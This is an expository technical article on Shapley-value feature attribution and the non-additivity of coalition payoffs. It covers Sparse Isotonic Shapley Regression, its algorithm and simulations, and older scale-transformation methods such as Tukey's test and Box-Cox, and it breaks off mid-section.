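# Non-additive payoffs in Shapley feature attribution, and monotone transformations that try to restore additivity

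## Coalition payoffs, the Shapley value and two meanings of additivity

Shapley feature attribution is a family of methods for dividing a statistical model's output or accuracy among its input variables, called features. If a bank's credit model uses income, age and existing debt, an attribution gives each a number, and the numbers add up to the quantity being divided. Lloyd Shapley published the division rule in 1953 in cooperative game theory, as a way to split the joint earnings of a group of players. Statisticians have applied it to regression models since 1980, at first without using its name, and machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain models too complex to read directly.

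The Shapley value is calculated from the worth of every subset of the features, and a subset's worth is seldom the sum of separate contributions from its features. For example, two features that carry the same information are worth no more together than either is alone, and a feature that is useless by itself may be valuable in combination with another. The Shapley value still assigns each feature a single number, and researchers disagree about how to interpret that number when the worths of the subsets are not such sums. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "additivity", which has two meanings in this literature.

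### From coalitions to the Shapley value

Let D be the set of all d features. A coalition is any subset S of D, and its payoff v(S) is a number that measures what it achieves. By convention, the empty coalition has payoff 0. If the raw measure is nonzero for the empty coalition, the analyst subtracts that value from every payoff. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) shows that this shift leaves every Shapley value unchanged, because Shapley values depend only on differences between payoffs.

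The difference that matters is the marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S that lacks it: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It usually depends on which features are already in S. Shapley's answer was to let the features join one at a time, in every possible order, and to average:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order of the features.

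A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, imagine a taxi that takes up to three passengers home along one road. Passenger 1 lives nearest and would pay 3 for the ride alone, passenger 2 would pay 7, and passenger 3, at the end of the road, would pay 10. A shared ride costs whatever the farthest passenger's ride costs, so each coalition is worth its largest member. The marginal contributions in the six possible orders are:

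| Order of joining | Passenger 1 | Passenger 2 | Passenger 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The Shapley values are therefore (1, 3, 6). This looks like a fair way to share a fare, but Fryer and colleagues devised the case as a warning to people who pick features by their Shapley values. If the passengers were features, the values would be a poor guide to which ones to keep, because a model with feature 3 alone would already reach the full payoff of 10, yet features 1 and 2 together receive 4 of the 10 units.

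### What the payoff measures

The oldest payoff in regular use is the R² of a refitted regression, the share of the outcome's variance that a linear model explains. The analyst fits a separate regression for each coalition, using only its features. Ten features require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regressions, which probably explains why the idea drew little notice when Lindeman and co-authors proposed it in 1980. Acemoglu and colleagues trace the idea from there through William Kruskal's "averaging over orderings" in the 1980s to a 2001 paper by Lipovetsky and Conklin, who explicitly used the Shapley value. R² is 0 for the empty coalition and never falls when a feature is added, so no feature can receive a negative share.

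SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, works with one trained model and does no refitting. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, set the payoff equal to the reduction in the model's expected loss, meaning its average error under some chosen measure:

v(S) = expected loss of the average prediction − expected loss when the model has the features in S

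If a classifier predicts the true class probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, v(S) is the mutual information between the outcome and the features in S, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. For a worse model, v(S) may not equal the mutual information, and giving the model one more feature can raise its loss.

Both of these payoffs describe performance over a whole dataset. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, whose payoff describes a single prediction. Here v(S) is the model's expected output given one instance's values for the features in S, minus its expected output given no feature values. An applicant's high income may raise the prediction while a missed payment lowers it, so payoffs can be negative and can fall as features join. For a classifier, the analyst must also decide whether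 "output" means a probability or its log-odds.

Most models cannot make a prediction with some of their inputs missing, so SAGE and SHAP usually fill in the absent features with many different values and average the resulting predictions. Conditional removal draws these values from the distribution of the absent features given the present ones, so an applicant with a high income gets high house prices too. Interventional removal draws them from the data at large, regardless of the present features. The two methods give the same Shapley values when the features are independent, but generally not otherwise. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) finds serious problems with both. Conditional removal requires knowing a different distribution for each of the 2ᵈ coalitions, and it can give credit to a feature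 the model never uses because that feature helps to predict one the model does use. Interventional removal avoids this but gives the model impossible inputs. For example, if a dataset's third feature is by construction the product of the first two, the filled-in value will almost never equal that product, so the attribution depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defends conditional removal as the only version consistent with both the laws of probability and the actual distribution of the data. Interventional removal is nevertheless mostly what people use in practice. The SAGE and SHAP papers define their payoffs conditionally, but their general-purpose algorithms sample interventionally because this takes far less computation.

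### An axiom about sums of payoffs

Averaging over orders is one rule among many that could turn payoffs into attributions. The case for it rests on four axioms, which in the notation of Sarpong and Commey, with the last one in its simplest form, are:

- **Efficiency.** The attributions φ₁(v), …, φ_d(v) sum to v(D), the payoff of all the features together.
- **Symmetry.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
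- **Null player.** If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every coalition S without i, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- **Additivity.** For any two payoffs v and w on the same features, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Some texts list three axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, for example, lists efficiency, symmetry and linearity, and includes the null-player condition in the efficiency axiom.

Shapley proved that the average over orders is the only rule that satisfies all of these axioms for every payoff with v(∅) = 0, whatever the payoff's shape. The axioms restrict the rule, so no pattern in a real dataset's payoffs could violate them.

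The additivity axiom applies to the taxi fare even though the fare is not a sum of separate amounts for each passenger. The road can be divided into three legs. The first adds 3 to the fare if anyone is in the car, the second adds 4 if passenger 2 or passenger 3 is, and the last adds 3 if passenger 3 is. Each leg is a payoff function, and the fare is the sum of the three. On the first leg the passengers are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 1. On the second leg passenger 1 is a null player, and the other two get 2 each. Passenger 3 alone pays the 3 for the last leg. By the additivity axiom, each passenger's Shapley value is the sum of their values on the three legs: 1 for passenger 1, 1 + 2 = 3 for passenger 2, and 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for passenger 3, the same values as before.

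The general proof follows the same plan with different building blocks. Any payoff is a weighted sum of elementary payoffs, each of which equals 1 for coalitions that contain a certain set T and 0 for all others. For an elementary payoff, the first three axioms require that each member of T gets 1/|T| and everyone else gets nothing. Additivity extends this result to the weighted sum.

The axiom is also useful in practice, because it makes SAGE values equal to the average, over the whole dataset, of the Shapley values computed for the loss on each instance. The addition here is of payoff functions from different instances, and it does not imply that the features' contributions add up within any one payoff function.

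Game theorists have doubted this axiom. Kumar and colleagues quote Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and add that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. Dropping the axiom, however, allows some very crude rules. One rule they consider gives nothing to null players and splits the total equally among the rest. Under this rule, each taxi passenger would pay 3.33, and every active feature of a linear model would get the same credit, whatever its coefficient.

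### A payoff that is itself a sum

A payoff v is additive if there are fixed numbers b₁, …, b_d such that, for every coalition S, v(S) is the sum of bᵢ over the features i in S. The marginal contribution of feature i is then bᵢ, whichever features are already present. Its Shapley value, the average of these contributions over all orders of joining, is therefore also bᵢ, which is the feature's stand-alone payoff, v({i}).

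R² is an additive payoff in linear regression with uncorrelated features. The full model's R² is the sum of the R² values from the single-feature regressions, as *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value* (2024) notes, and the same then holds for every smaller coalition. The payoff for a single prediction is also additive when the model is linear and the features are independent. Each feature then contributes its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

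Even simple cases can break additivity. Suppose a feature reaches an R² of 0.6 alone, and the dataset also contains an exact copy of it. The copy reaches 0.6 too, and so does the pair, where an additive payoff would need 1.2. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.3, half of what it achieves alone. Additivity fails in the opposite direction for a model that multiplies its features. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the features are independent with mean 0, the expected product stays at 0 until the last feature joins the coalition. Each feature therefore gets the same share, f(x)/d, even if one of them has a far larger value than the others. They take this as evidence that people learn little about non-additive models from the Shapley value. The example shows that a well-defined attribution can be uninformative, but not that it is miscalculated, and an equal split is hard to improve on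 when the payoff depends on having every feature at once.

Duplicates and products are extreme cases, but Covert and colleagues expect predictive power to be non-additive in most prediction problems. They describe SAGE values as the coefficients of an additive approximation of the true payoff. This description leads to another way of deriving the Shapley value.

### The Shapley value as an additive fit

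Suppose an analyst wants to approximate v by an additive payoff and so looks for one coefficient per feature. A natural method is weighted least squares, which chooses b₁, …, b_d to minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − Σ bᵢ ]²

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions except the empty and the full one, and the inner sum over the features in S. Take the weights to be

w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

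with C(d, |S|) the number of coalitions of that size, and impose two end constraints: the fitted payoff must equal 0 for the empty coalition and v(D) for the full one. The coefficients that solve this problem are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved this for SHAP, and Charnes and colleagues had published an equivalent result in econometrics in 1988. The weight formula divides by zero at the two end coalitions, and Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, read the resulting infinite weights as the two constraints in another form. KernelSHAP, the sampling algorithm in their title, estimates Shapley values by running this regression on a random selection of coalitions.

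The weights favour coalitions that are very small or very large. With ten features, a coalition of one has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014, a seventieth as much. So the Shapley value is the best additive fit only under this weighting, and other weightings produce other attributions. Covert and colleagues collect several of them in *Explaining by Removing*. Weighting all coalitions equally and dropping the end constraints gives the Banzhaf value, which game theorists first developed to measure voting power. For the taxi it is (0.75, 2.75, 5.75), which adds up to 9.25, less than the full fare. Weighting only the empty and single-feature coalitions gives the stand-alone payoffs.

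With three features the Shapley weights all happen to equal 1/3, so in the taxi example the fit is ordinary least squares with the total held at 10. It can be set beside the actual payoffs, along with the simpler idea of adding up what each passenger would pay alone:

| Coalition | Payoff | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of stand-alone payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {2} | 7 | 3 | 7 |
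| {3} | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| {1, 2} | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| {2, 3} | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The Shapley values reproduce the payoff of the full car but fall short for the other six coalitions in the table, by between 1 and 4 units. The squared errors add up to 55, the lowest total for any division of the 10 units; an equal split gives about 80. The stand-alone payoffs are right for single passengers by construction, but they are too high for every shared ride and add up to twice the true fare for the full car. No three numbers can reproduce every payoff in the table, because the single rides fix them at 3, 7 and 10, and passengers 1 and 2 would then have to cost 10 together instead of 7.

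How much this misfit matters depends on how one interprets the Shapley value. Shapley's theorem has no noise in it and covers every payoff, additive or not, and the least-squares result is likewise an identity that holds for any v. *Beyond Additivity* (Jialai She, 2025) turns the regression into a statistical model, in which each coalition's payoff is a sum of true feature contributions plus independent Gaussian noise, with more noise where the Shapley weight is smaller. Under this model, Shapley's framework "implicitly assumes" an additive payoff, and payoffs that are bounded, skewed or heavy-tailed are likely to break the assumption. The assumption is needed when the attributions are also expected to predict the payoffs of smaller coalitions. Many users probably do expect that, and in the taxi example they would be wrong about every coalition but the full one.

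There are three main responses to such a misfit. Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), proposed by She, assumes that the payoffs are on a distorted scale and learns a strictly increasing transformation under which the contributions do add. Researchers who use interaction indices, which give credit to groups of features as well as to single ones, regard the 3 units missing from the pair {1, 2} as a real overlap between the two features and would report it. Others consider the scale part of the question, so someone who asks about a probability should expect different attributions, and different departures from additivity, than someone who asks about its log-odds.

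## The case for learning a new payoff scale: Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression

Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR) attributes the mismatch between payoffs and sums of feature contributions to the scale on which payoffs are measured. For example, two machines that each produce 60 decibels produce about 63 together. The decibel values don't add because the scale is logarithmic, not because one machine muffles the other. The underlying sound power does add. According to She, many payoffs are similarly distorted measurements of additive quantities. SISR estimates a transformation, T, that undoes this distortion, along with the features' contributions, without requiring the analyst to choose a formula for T in advance.

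### Least squares read as a Gaussian model

The argument begins with the weighted regression whose coefficients are the Shapley values. Weighted least squares has a standard justification in statistics. If each observation is a mean plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the log-likelihood is, up to a constant, −½ Σ (observation − mean)² / σ². Maximising it is the same as minimising squared errors with weights 1/σ². Working backwards from this fact, She asks which payoffs would make the Shapley weights w(S) the right ones, and arrives at

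v(S) ~ N( Σ βⱼ , σ²(S) ), with σ²(S) proportional to 1/w(S)

where the sum runs over the features in S and the payoffs of different coalitions are independent. The empty and the full coalition have infinite weight and therefore no noise.

An R² payoff does not fit this model because it lies between 0 and 1, while a Gaussian variable is unbounded, and because its values do not add up when features overlap, as with the duplicated feature. Skewed payoffs violate the model's assumption of symmetric noise. Heavy-tailed payoffs distort the fit because squaring the errors lets a few extreme coalitions pull it towards them.

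The Shapley value requires none of these assumptions, since the least-squares result holds for any payoffs. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) proves this by checking payoffs that equal 1 for one coalition and 0 for the rest, which is enough because both the Shapley formula and the regression solution are linear in the payoffs. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) shows that every linear attribution rule arises from some least-squares problem, so one could equally attach a Gaussian model to the Banzhaf value. The noise is also hard to take literally. With a fixed model and dataset, each coalition has one definite payoff, apart from sampling error, and coalitions that share most of their features are unlikely to have independent errors.

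The Gaussian model is more convincing as a description of when Shapley values summarise all the payoffs well. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this use of the model without assuming any distribution. It shows that ranking players by the Shapley value, or by several related values, amounts to fitting an additive approximation to the payoff and ranking players by its coefficients. If the approximation is poor, the ranking has little support, and it is worth looking for a scale on which the approximation improves.

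### Contributions that add on another scale

SISR keeps the Gaussian model but applies it to transformed payoffs:

T(v(S)) ~ N( Σ T(βⱼ) , σ²(S) )

Here T is strictly increasing with T(0) = 0. Without the noise, the payoff of a coalition is v(S) = T⁻¹( Σ T(βⱼ) ). T converts each contribution to the new scale, where the contributions are added, and T⁻¹ converts the total back into a payoff. The contribution of feature j on the new scale is γⱼ = T(βⱼ).

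One curve can produce many kinds of payoff. The table shows what two features worth 0.5 each are worth together under different choices of T.

| T(x) | Payoff of a coalition | Two features worth 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| x | Σ βⱼ | 1.00 |
| x² | √( Σ βⱼ² ) | 0.71 |
| eˣ − 1 | ln( 1 + Σ (e^βⱼ − 1) ) | 0.83 |
| x / (1 − x) | Σ oⱼ / (1 + Σ oⱼ), with oⱼ = βⱼ / (1 − βⱼ) | 0.67 |
| ln(1 + x) | Π (1 + βⱼ) − 1 | 1.25 |

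When contributions are non-negative, a T that curves upwards makes the pair worth less than the sum of its members' separate values, as happens when features overlap, while a T that flattens out, like the logarithm, makes the pair worth more.

The fourth row is the simplest case of what She calls the odds form, T(x) = Φ(x) / (1 − Φ(x)), where Φ is the distribution function of a continuous random variable. In this row, Φ is the distribution function of the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The payoff then approaches 1 as features join but never reaches it, which suits a bounded measure like R². Only distributions with Φ(0) = 0 qualify, because otherwise T(0) would not be 0.

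The power form T(x) = xᵏ can closely approximate the taxi fare of Fryer and colleagues, in which a shared ride costs as much as the highest single fare among its passengers. With single fares of 3, 7 and 10, the full car costs 10. The predicted fare is 20 with k = 1, 12.57 with k = 2 and 10.03 with k = 10. With k = 10, the predictions for the other shared rides are also within 0.03 of the true fares. The predictions approach the true fares as k grows, but no finite power reproduces them exactly.

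The logarithm in the last row best shows why a researcher might prefer a transformation to a list of interactions. For two features, the payoff expands to β₁ + β₂ + β₁β₂, and with more features it contains products of every order. With ten features, an analyst who decomposed the payoff on its original scale could report up to 1,013 interaction terms, all of which the logarithm would remove. She argues that interaction methods assume the payoff is a "clean, faithful, and Gaussian measure of model worth", when preprocessing, the choice of loss or sampling approximations may have distorted it. A single increasing curve is a much simpler explanation than a thousand interactions, and scientists would ordinarily prefer it where it fits the payoffs about as well.

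### What β measures, and the total it no longer sums to

Suppose the T-additive model holds exactly. For a coalition with one member it states that T(v({j})) = T(βⱼ). Since T is strictly increasing, the two arguments must be equal:

βⱼ = v({j})

A feature's contribution on the original scale is its stand-alone payoff. The taxi passengers would get about 3, 7 and 10, whereas their Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6. An analyst who trusted the model completely could get every βⱼ from the d single-feature payoffs, without the other coalitions or the function T. Those payoffs would also rank the features in the same order as the γⱼ, because T preserves order.

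The estimation is still useful. When payoffs are noisy, SISR estimates γⱼ from all the coalitions and then computes βⱼ as T⁻¹(γⱼ), which need not equal the single noisy payoff of feature j alone. The fit also yields T, which describes how contributions combine, and the γⱼ, which measure the features on the scale where they add. The identity also provides a quick test of T-additivity. If the estimated βⱼ lie far from the stand-alone payoffs, and noise cannot explain the gap, the payoffs are not T-additive.

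The second consequence is that SISR gives up the efficiency axiom on the original scale. For the full set of features, the model gives T(v(D)) = Σ T(βⱼ), so the γⱼ add up to the transformed payoff. The βⱼ do not add up to v(D) unless T is a straight line or the numbers happen to cancel.

If two features are worth 3 and 4 alone and 5 together, T(x) = x² makes the payoffs exactly additive. The contributions βⱼ on the original scale are 3 and 4, which sum to 7 rather than 5. On the squared scale, the contributions γⱼ are 9 and 16, which sum to the transformed total of 25. The charts in She's paper report each γⱼ divided by their sum, which here gives 36% and 64%. Applied to the actual payoff of 5, these shares would assign 1.8 and 3.2, whereas the Shapley values are 2 and 3. Both pairs sum to 5, but the Shapley values divide it using marginal contributions on the original scale, while the other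 pair uses percentages calculated from the squared payoff.

How much the loss of efficiency matters depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues note that researchers often regard efficiency as a redundant normalisation when only the ranking matters. They also cite experiments in which variants of the Shapley value without efficiency did better in practical tasks. But an analyst who has to divide explained variance or a sum of money among features needs efficiency, because the parts have to add up to the total.

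SISR also breaks the additivity axiom. It learns T from the payoff, so the sum of two payoffs may get a different T from either one, and the attributions for the sum need not equal the sum of the separate attributions. Li and colleagues also offer some defence of this. They judge a ranking by adding players in order and summing the payoffs along the way. They quickly found, by random search, two payoffs on four players for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each payoff separately and the worst possible for their sum.

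### What SISR minimises

In terms of the γⱼ, the method chooses T and γ together to minimise

Σ w(S) × [ T(v(S)) − Σ γⱼ ]²

under three conditions: T is strictly increasing, at most s of the γⱼ differ from 0, and the squares of the γⱼ sum to 1. The outer sum runs over all coalitions and the inner sum over the features in S. The errors are on the transformed scale because that is where the model places its Gaussian noise.

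The last condition, that γ has length 1, rules out the useless solution in which T and all the γⱼ are 0. Without it, that solution would have the smallest loss, and dividing T and all the γⱼ by 1,000 would reduce the loss by a factor of a million without improving the fit. Any other positive length would work too, since it would only rescale T and γ by a common factor. Multiplying all the payoffs by a constant also leaves the solution for γ unchanged.

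The limit s on the number of features makes the explanation sparse. Many analysts compute Shapley values for every feature and then discard the small ones, an approach that She criticises as greedy, inefficient when there are many features, and liable to give unfaithful explanations or a poor selection. Another common approach penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which shrinks the surviving ones towards 0 and often selects the wrong features when features are correlated. Limiting the number of features directly avoids this shrinkage. If the analyst has no number in mind, She recommends choosing s with the risk inflation criterion, a rule from regression that penalises each additional variable.

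### One round of the algorithm

The program works on payoffs shifted so that v(∅) = 0. It can't compute with infinite weights, so it gives the empty and full coalitions a large finite weight, such as ten times the largest of the other weights. The transformed total then matches the sum of the γⱼ closely but not exactly.

The loss depends on the unknown function T only through its values at the observed payoffs. SISR therefore replaces T with a list of 2ᵈ numbers t(S), one for each coalition, and requires t(S) ≤ t(R) whenever v(S) < v(R). The only difference from the original problem is that T may now be flat in places where it previously had to rise strictly. The list starts as a copy of the payoffs, multiplied by a large constant when they are small, and all the γⱼ start at 0. SISR then alternates between improving γ with t fixed and improving t with γ fixed.

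**The gradient step.** With t fixed, the program compares the sum of the current γⱼ in each coalition with its target t(S) and moves each γⱼ in the direction that reduces the errors:

yⱼ = γⱼ + (1/ρ) Σ w(S) × [ t(S) − Σ γᵢ ]

The outer sum covers the coalitions that contain j. If these coalitions fall short of their targets overall, feature j gets more credit. The number ρ, which limits the step size, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix whose entry for features i and j is the total weight of the coalitions that contain both.

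**Hard thresholding and scaling.** The program keeps the s entries of y with the largest absolute values, sets the rest to 0, and divides the result by its Euclidean length. With four features and s = 2, suppose the gradient step gives y = (1.2, 0.3, −0.9, 0.2). Thresholding leaves (1.2, 0, −0.9, 0), which has length 1.5, so the new γ is (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). Thresholding keeps large negative contributions as well as large positive ones. The program repeats the gradient step, thresholding and scaling until γ converges.

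With γ fixed, the program lists the coalitions in ascending order of payoff, adds up each one's members' γⱼ, and finds the non-decreasing list of numbers closest to these sums. This is isotonic regression, which several statisticians developed independently in the 1950s for cases where a researcher knows that a relationship rises but not what shape it has. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) describes the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which computes this fit. The algorithm starts with each sum in its own block. Wherever a block has a lower value than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their weighted mean, until no such pair remains.

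Suppose five coalitions with equal weights, listed in ascending order of payoff, have the sums 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The second and third sums are out of order, so they merge into a block with mean 0.35. That is still above the fourth sum, so the fourth joins the block and the mean falls to 0.3. The new values of t are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. If the fourth coalition had twice the weight of the others, the middle three values would be 0.275.

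SISR needs a rule for coalitions with equal payoffs. In She's paper, the ordering condition applies only when one payoff is strictly lower, so tied coalitions may get different values of t. Slides for a talk by She instead require tied coalitions to share a value. De Leeuw and colleagues call these the primary and secondary approaches, respectively, and say that practitioners mostly use the primary one. Both have drawbacks for SISR. Under the primary approach, T may assign two values to the same payoff, in which case it is no longer a function. Ties are rare among R² values but common in a payoff like the taxi fare.

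When the alternation ends, the pairs (v(S), t(S)) are points on the estimated curve T. Inverting this curve at γⱼ gives βⱼ. Where the curve is flat, several payoffs share one value of T, and She suggests averaging those payoffs before interpolating.

Once the starting values are set, the calculation uses only the order in which the payoffs rank the coalitions. This is perhaps the best argument for the method. If one analyst measures a model with a loss and another uses an increasing function of that loss, they get the same ordering conditions and therefore the same optimal γ, whereas their Shapley values may differ. The drawback is that an ordering contains less information than the payoffs and may be compatible with more than one γ.

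The main practical obstacle is the number of coalitions. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, but 25 have more than 33 million, and the isotonic step runs over all of them. The paper puts the practical limit at about 25 features unless the analyst samples coalitions or uses an approximate solver.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 1 justifies the threshold and the scaling by showing that, for any nonzero vector y, no unit vector with at most s nonzero entries is closer to y than the one this procedure produces. The squared distance from a unit vector γ to y is ‖y‖² + 1 − 2⟨y, γ⟩, so minimizing the distance means maximizing the inner product. Once the s positions are fixed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best γ is proportional to the part of y in those positions. The inner product then equals the length of that part, which is greatest when the positions hold the s entries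 of y that are largest in absolute value.

Theorem 2 concerns repeated updates of γ with t fixed. If ρ is at least the eigenvalue described above, the loss never rises, whatever sparse unit vector the program starts from. If ρ is strictly larger than the eigenvalue, the steps also shrink towards 0. Each update minimises a quadratic function that equals the loss at the current γ and is at least as large everywhere else, so the update cannot raise the loss. The isotonic step cannot raise it either, because it finds the best t for the current γ. The guarantee therefore extends to the whole alternation after the first update of γ.

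She calls this a global convergence guarantee. In optimisation, the phrase usually means that a result holds from every starting point. Here the result is that the loss converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value. The unit-length condition and the limit on the number of features both make the problem non-convex, so different starting points can lead to different solutions, some worse than others. A careful user would run the program from several starting points and compare the losses.

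### Tests with known answers

Simulations can test whether SISR recovers a known transformation T built into the data. The first test used ten features whose γⱼ double from one to the next, so the 1,024 coalition sums are evenly spaced from 0 to about 1.73. To add noise, the simulation replaced these sums with random numbers drawn uniformly from the same range and sorted in ascending order. It then applied the inverse of T to convert them to payoffs. The test covered six transformations: the square root, the fifth root, an exponential, a logarithm, a tangent and the normal distribution function. In all six cases, the estimated curve was close to the true one.

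This is good evidence that the method can fit very different shapes without a formula. But the test is easy, because sorting the random numbers keeps the coalitions in the correct order, and the isotonic step uses only that order. The doubling pattern also has a weakness, because any contributions in which each feature outweighs all the smaller ones combined would rank the coalitions the same way and fit equally well.

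Another simulation used the winner-takes-all payoff with 20 features worth 1, 2, …, 20. SISR recovered a steeply rising curve, and the estimated γⱼ had a correlation of almost 1.00 with the estimated T evaluated at the true contributions. Both quantities come from the same fit, so the correlation mainly confirms that the solution is consistent with the single-feature payoffs.

In the more demanding sparsity test, three features had equal γⱼ of 1/√3, the others had 0, and the true T was a cube root. The noise followed the Gaussian model, with variance σ₀²/w(S). The method could keep at most four features, which is one and a half times the true number, rounded down. Each fit received two scores, both averaged over 100 runs. Affinity is 100 times the inner product of the estimated and true γ, so 100 means identical directions. Support is the percentage of the three relevant features that the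 fit retained.

| Features | σ₀ = 0.001 | σ₀ = 0.01 | σ₀ = 0.1 | σ₀ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.6 / 100% | 99.5 / 100% | 88.7 / 98.7% | 66.2 / 80.7% |
| 15 | 99.8 / 100% | 97.8 / 100% | 70.9 / 98.0% | 57.6 / 73.3% |
| 20 | 99.9 / 100% | 80.3 / 100% | 63.2 / 96.0% | 54.3 / 65.3% |
| 25 | 87.9 / 100% | 70.5 / 100% | 60.6 / 90.7% | 52.1 / 62.0% |

*Each cell gives affinity, then support.*

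The method is much better at finding the relevant features than at estimating their contributions. With 25 features and σ₀ = 0.01, it found all three in every run, but the affinity was only 70.5. Giving all the weight to a single relevant feature would produce an affinity of 57.7, so 52.1 is a poor score. The 62% support in the same cell is still far better than chance, because four features picked at random from 25 would include 16% of the relevant ones on average.

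Part of the decline down each column comes from growing noise. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the Shapley weights, which shrink rapidly for medium-sized coalitions as features are added. At σ₀ = 0.001, the noise standard deviation is about 0.03 for a coalition of five out of ten features, but about 5.8 for a coalition of 12 out of 25, more than three times the largest transformed payoff in the simulation. With 25 features, almost all the usable information is therefore in the very small and very large coalitions, which makes it impressive that the method finds the right features at all.

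She reports that at low noise, affinity was noticeably worse without the limit on the number of features, but gives no figures. The table also has no column for ordinary Shapley values on the same payoffs, so it does not show how much the learned transformation improved on them. Because the data came from the T-additive model, the test cannot show how SISR behaves when no suitable T exists. Its other trials, on R² payoffs from simulated regressions and on real datasets, use payoffs whose true scale is unknown. Measures of uncertainty would be especially useful there, but the method provides no standard errors or confidence intervals. She lists this as a limitation, along with the risk that a few extreme payoffs will distort T and bias the attributions.

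### Extensions to other errors and to interactions

Squared error is the natural loss for Gaussian noise, and generalised linear models extend regression to other kinds of data, such as counts and yes-or-no outcomes. She shows that SISR can be extended in the same way. The loss for a coalition becomes −ηy + b(η), where η is the sum of its γⱼ, y is its transformed payoff, and b depends on the chosen distribution. Setting b(η) = η²/2 recovers the original method. The threshold and the scaling do not change, the isotonic step changes to suit the new loss, and in the logistic case the lower limit on ρ falls to a quarter of its former value. But payoffs are rarely counts or binary outcomes, and the connection with the Shapley value weakens when the noise is not Gaussian. She has found no compelling application and leaves the idea undeveloped.

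The other extension would add interaction terms on the transformed scale, making T(v(S)) the sum of the individual contributions and terms for pairs in S, and possibly for larger groups. T would account for the distortion of the scale, and the interaction terms would capture any remaining synergy. She considers this promising but computationally demanding. It would also need a rule for dividing the misfit between T and the interaction terms. For example, a payoff of (1 + β₁)(1 + β₂) − 1 fits perfectly on a logarithmic scale with no interaction, and equally well on its original scale with an interaction of β₁β₂.

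## Other ways to find a scale on which effects add

Researchers looked for scales on which effects add long before anyone needed to explain a machine-learning model. A crop trial with two fertilisers, a psychologist's ratings of objects that differ in two respects and a geneticist's measurements of organisms with several mutations all give an outcome for each combination of factors. Coalition payoffs have the same structure, with each feature as a factor that is either absent or present. When effects did not add, researchers in all three fields considered that the scale might be the cause and developed ways to estimate a better one.

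### Tukey's test and the power family

In 1949 the statistician John Tukey published a test for the kind of non-additivity that a distorted scale tends to produce. It applies to a table with one measurement per cell. The analyst calculates the overall mean m, the effect aᵢ of each row (the row's mean minus m) and the effect bⱼ of each column. In an additive table, every cell would equal m + aᵢ + bⱼ, apart from noise. A separate interaction for every cell would fit any table perfectly and leave nothing from which to estimate the noise, so Tukey added a single term, λaᵢbⱼ, and tested whether λ was further from 0 than noise could explain.

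A multiplication table shows how this works:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| Row 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| Row 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

*Each cell gives the measurement, then the additive prediction.*

The mean m is 4, and the row and column effects are −2, 0 and 2. The additive predictions are wrong only in the corners, by 1 or −1, and the products aᵢbⱼ there are 4 or −4 with matching signs, so λ = 0.25 removes the whole error. Tukey's estimate also suggests raising the data to the power 1 − λm. Here that power is 0, which by convention means taking logarithms, and the logarithms of a multiplication table are exactly additive.

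The test works because a smooth curve applied to a sum of effects departs from additivity mainly through products of those effects. It has little power to detect an interaction confined to one unusual cell. A significant λ does not prove that the scale causes the non-additivity, since a real interaction between the strongest row and the strongest column can produce the same pattern.

George Box and David Cox turned the choice of power into an estimation problem in 1964. Their family of transformations is (y^λ − 1)/λ, or ln y when λ = 0 (this λ is a power, unlike Tukey's). They assumed that for some λ the transformed data follow a linear model with normal errors of constant variance. For each trial value of λ, the analyst fits the model by least squares, notes the residual sum of squares RSS(λ), and calculates the log-likelihood, up to a constant:

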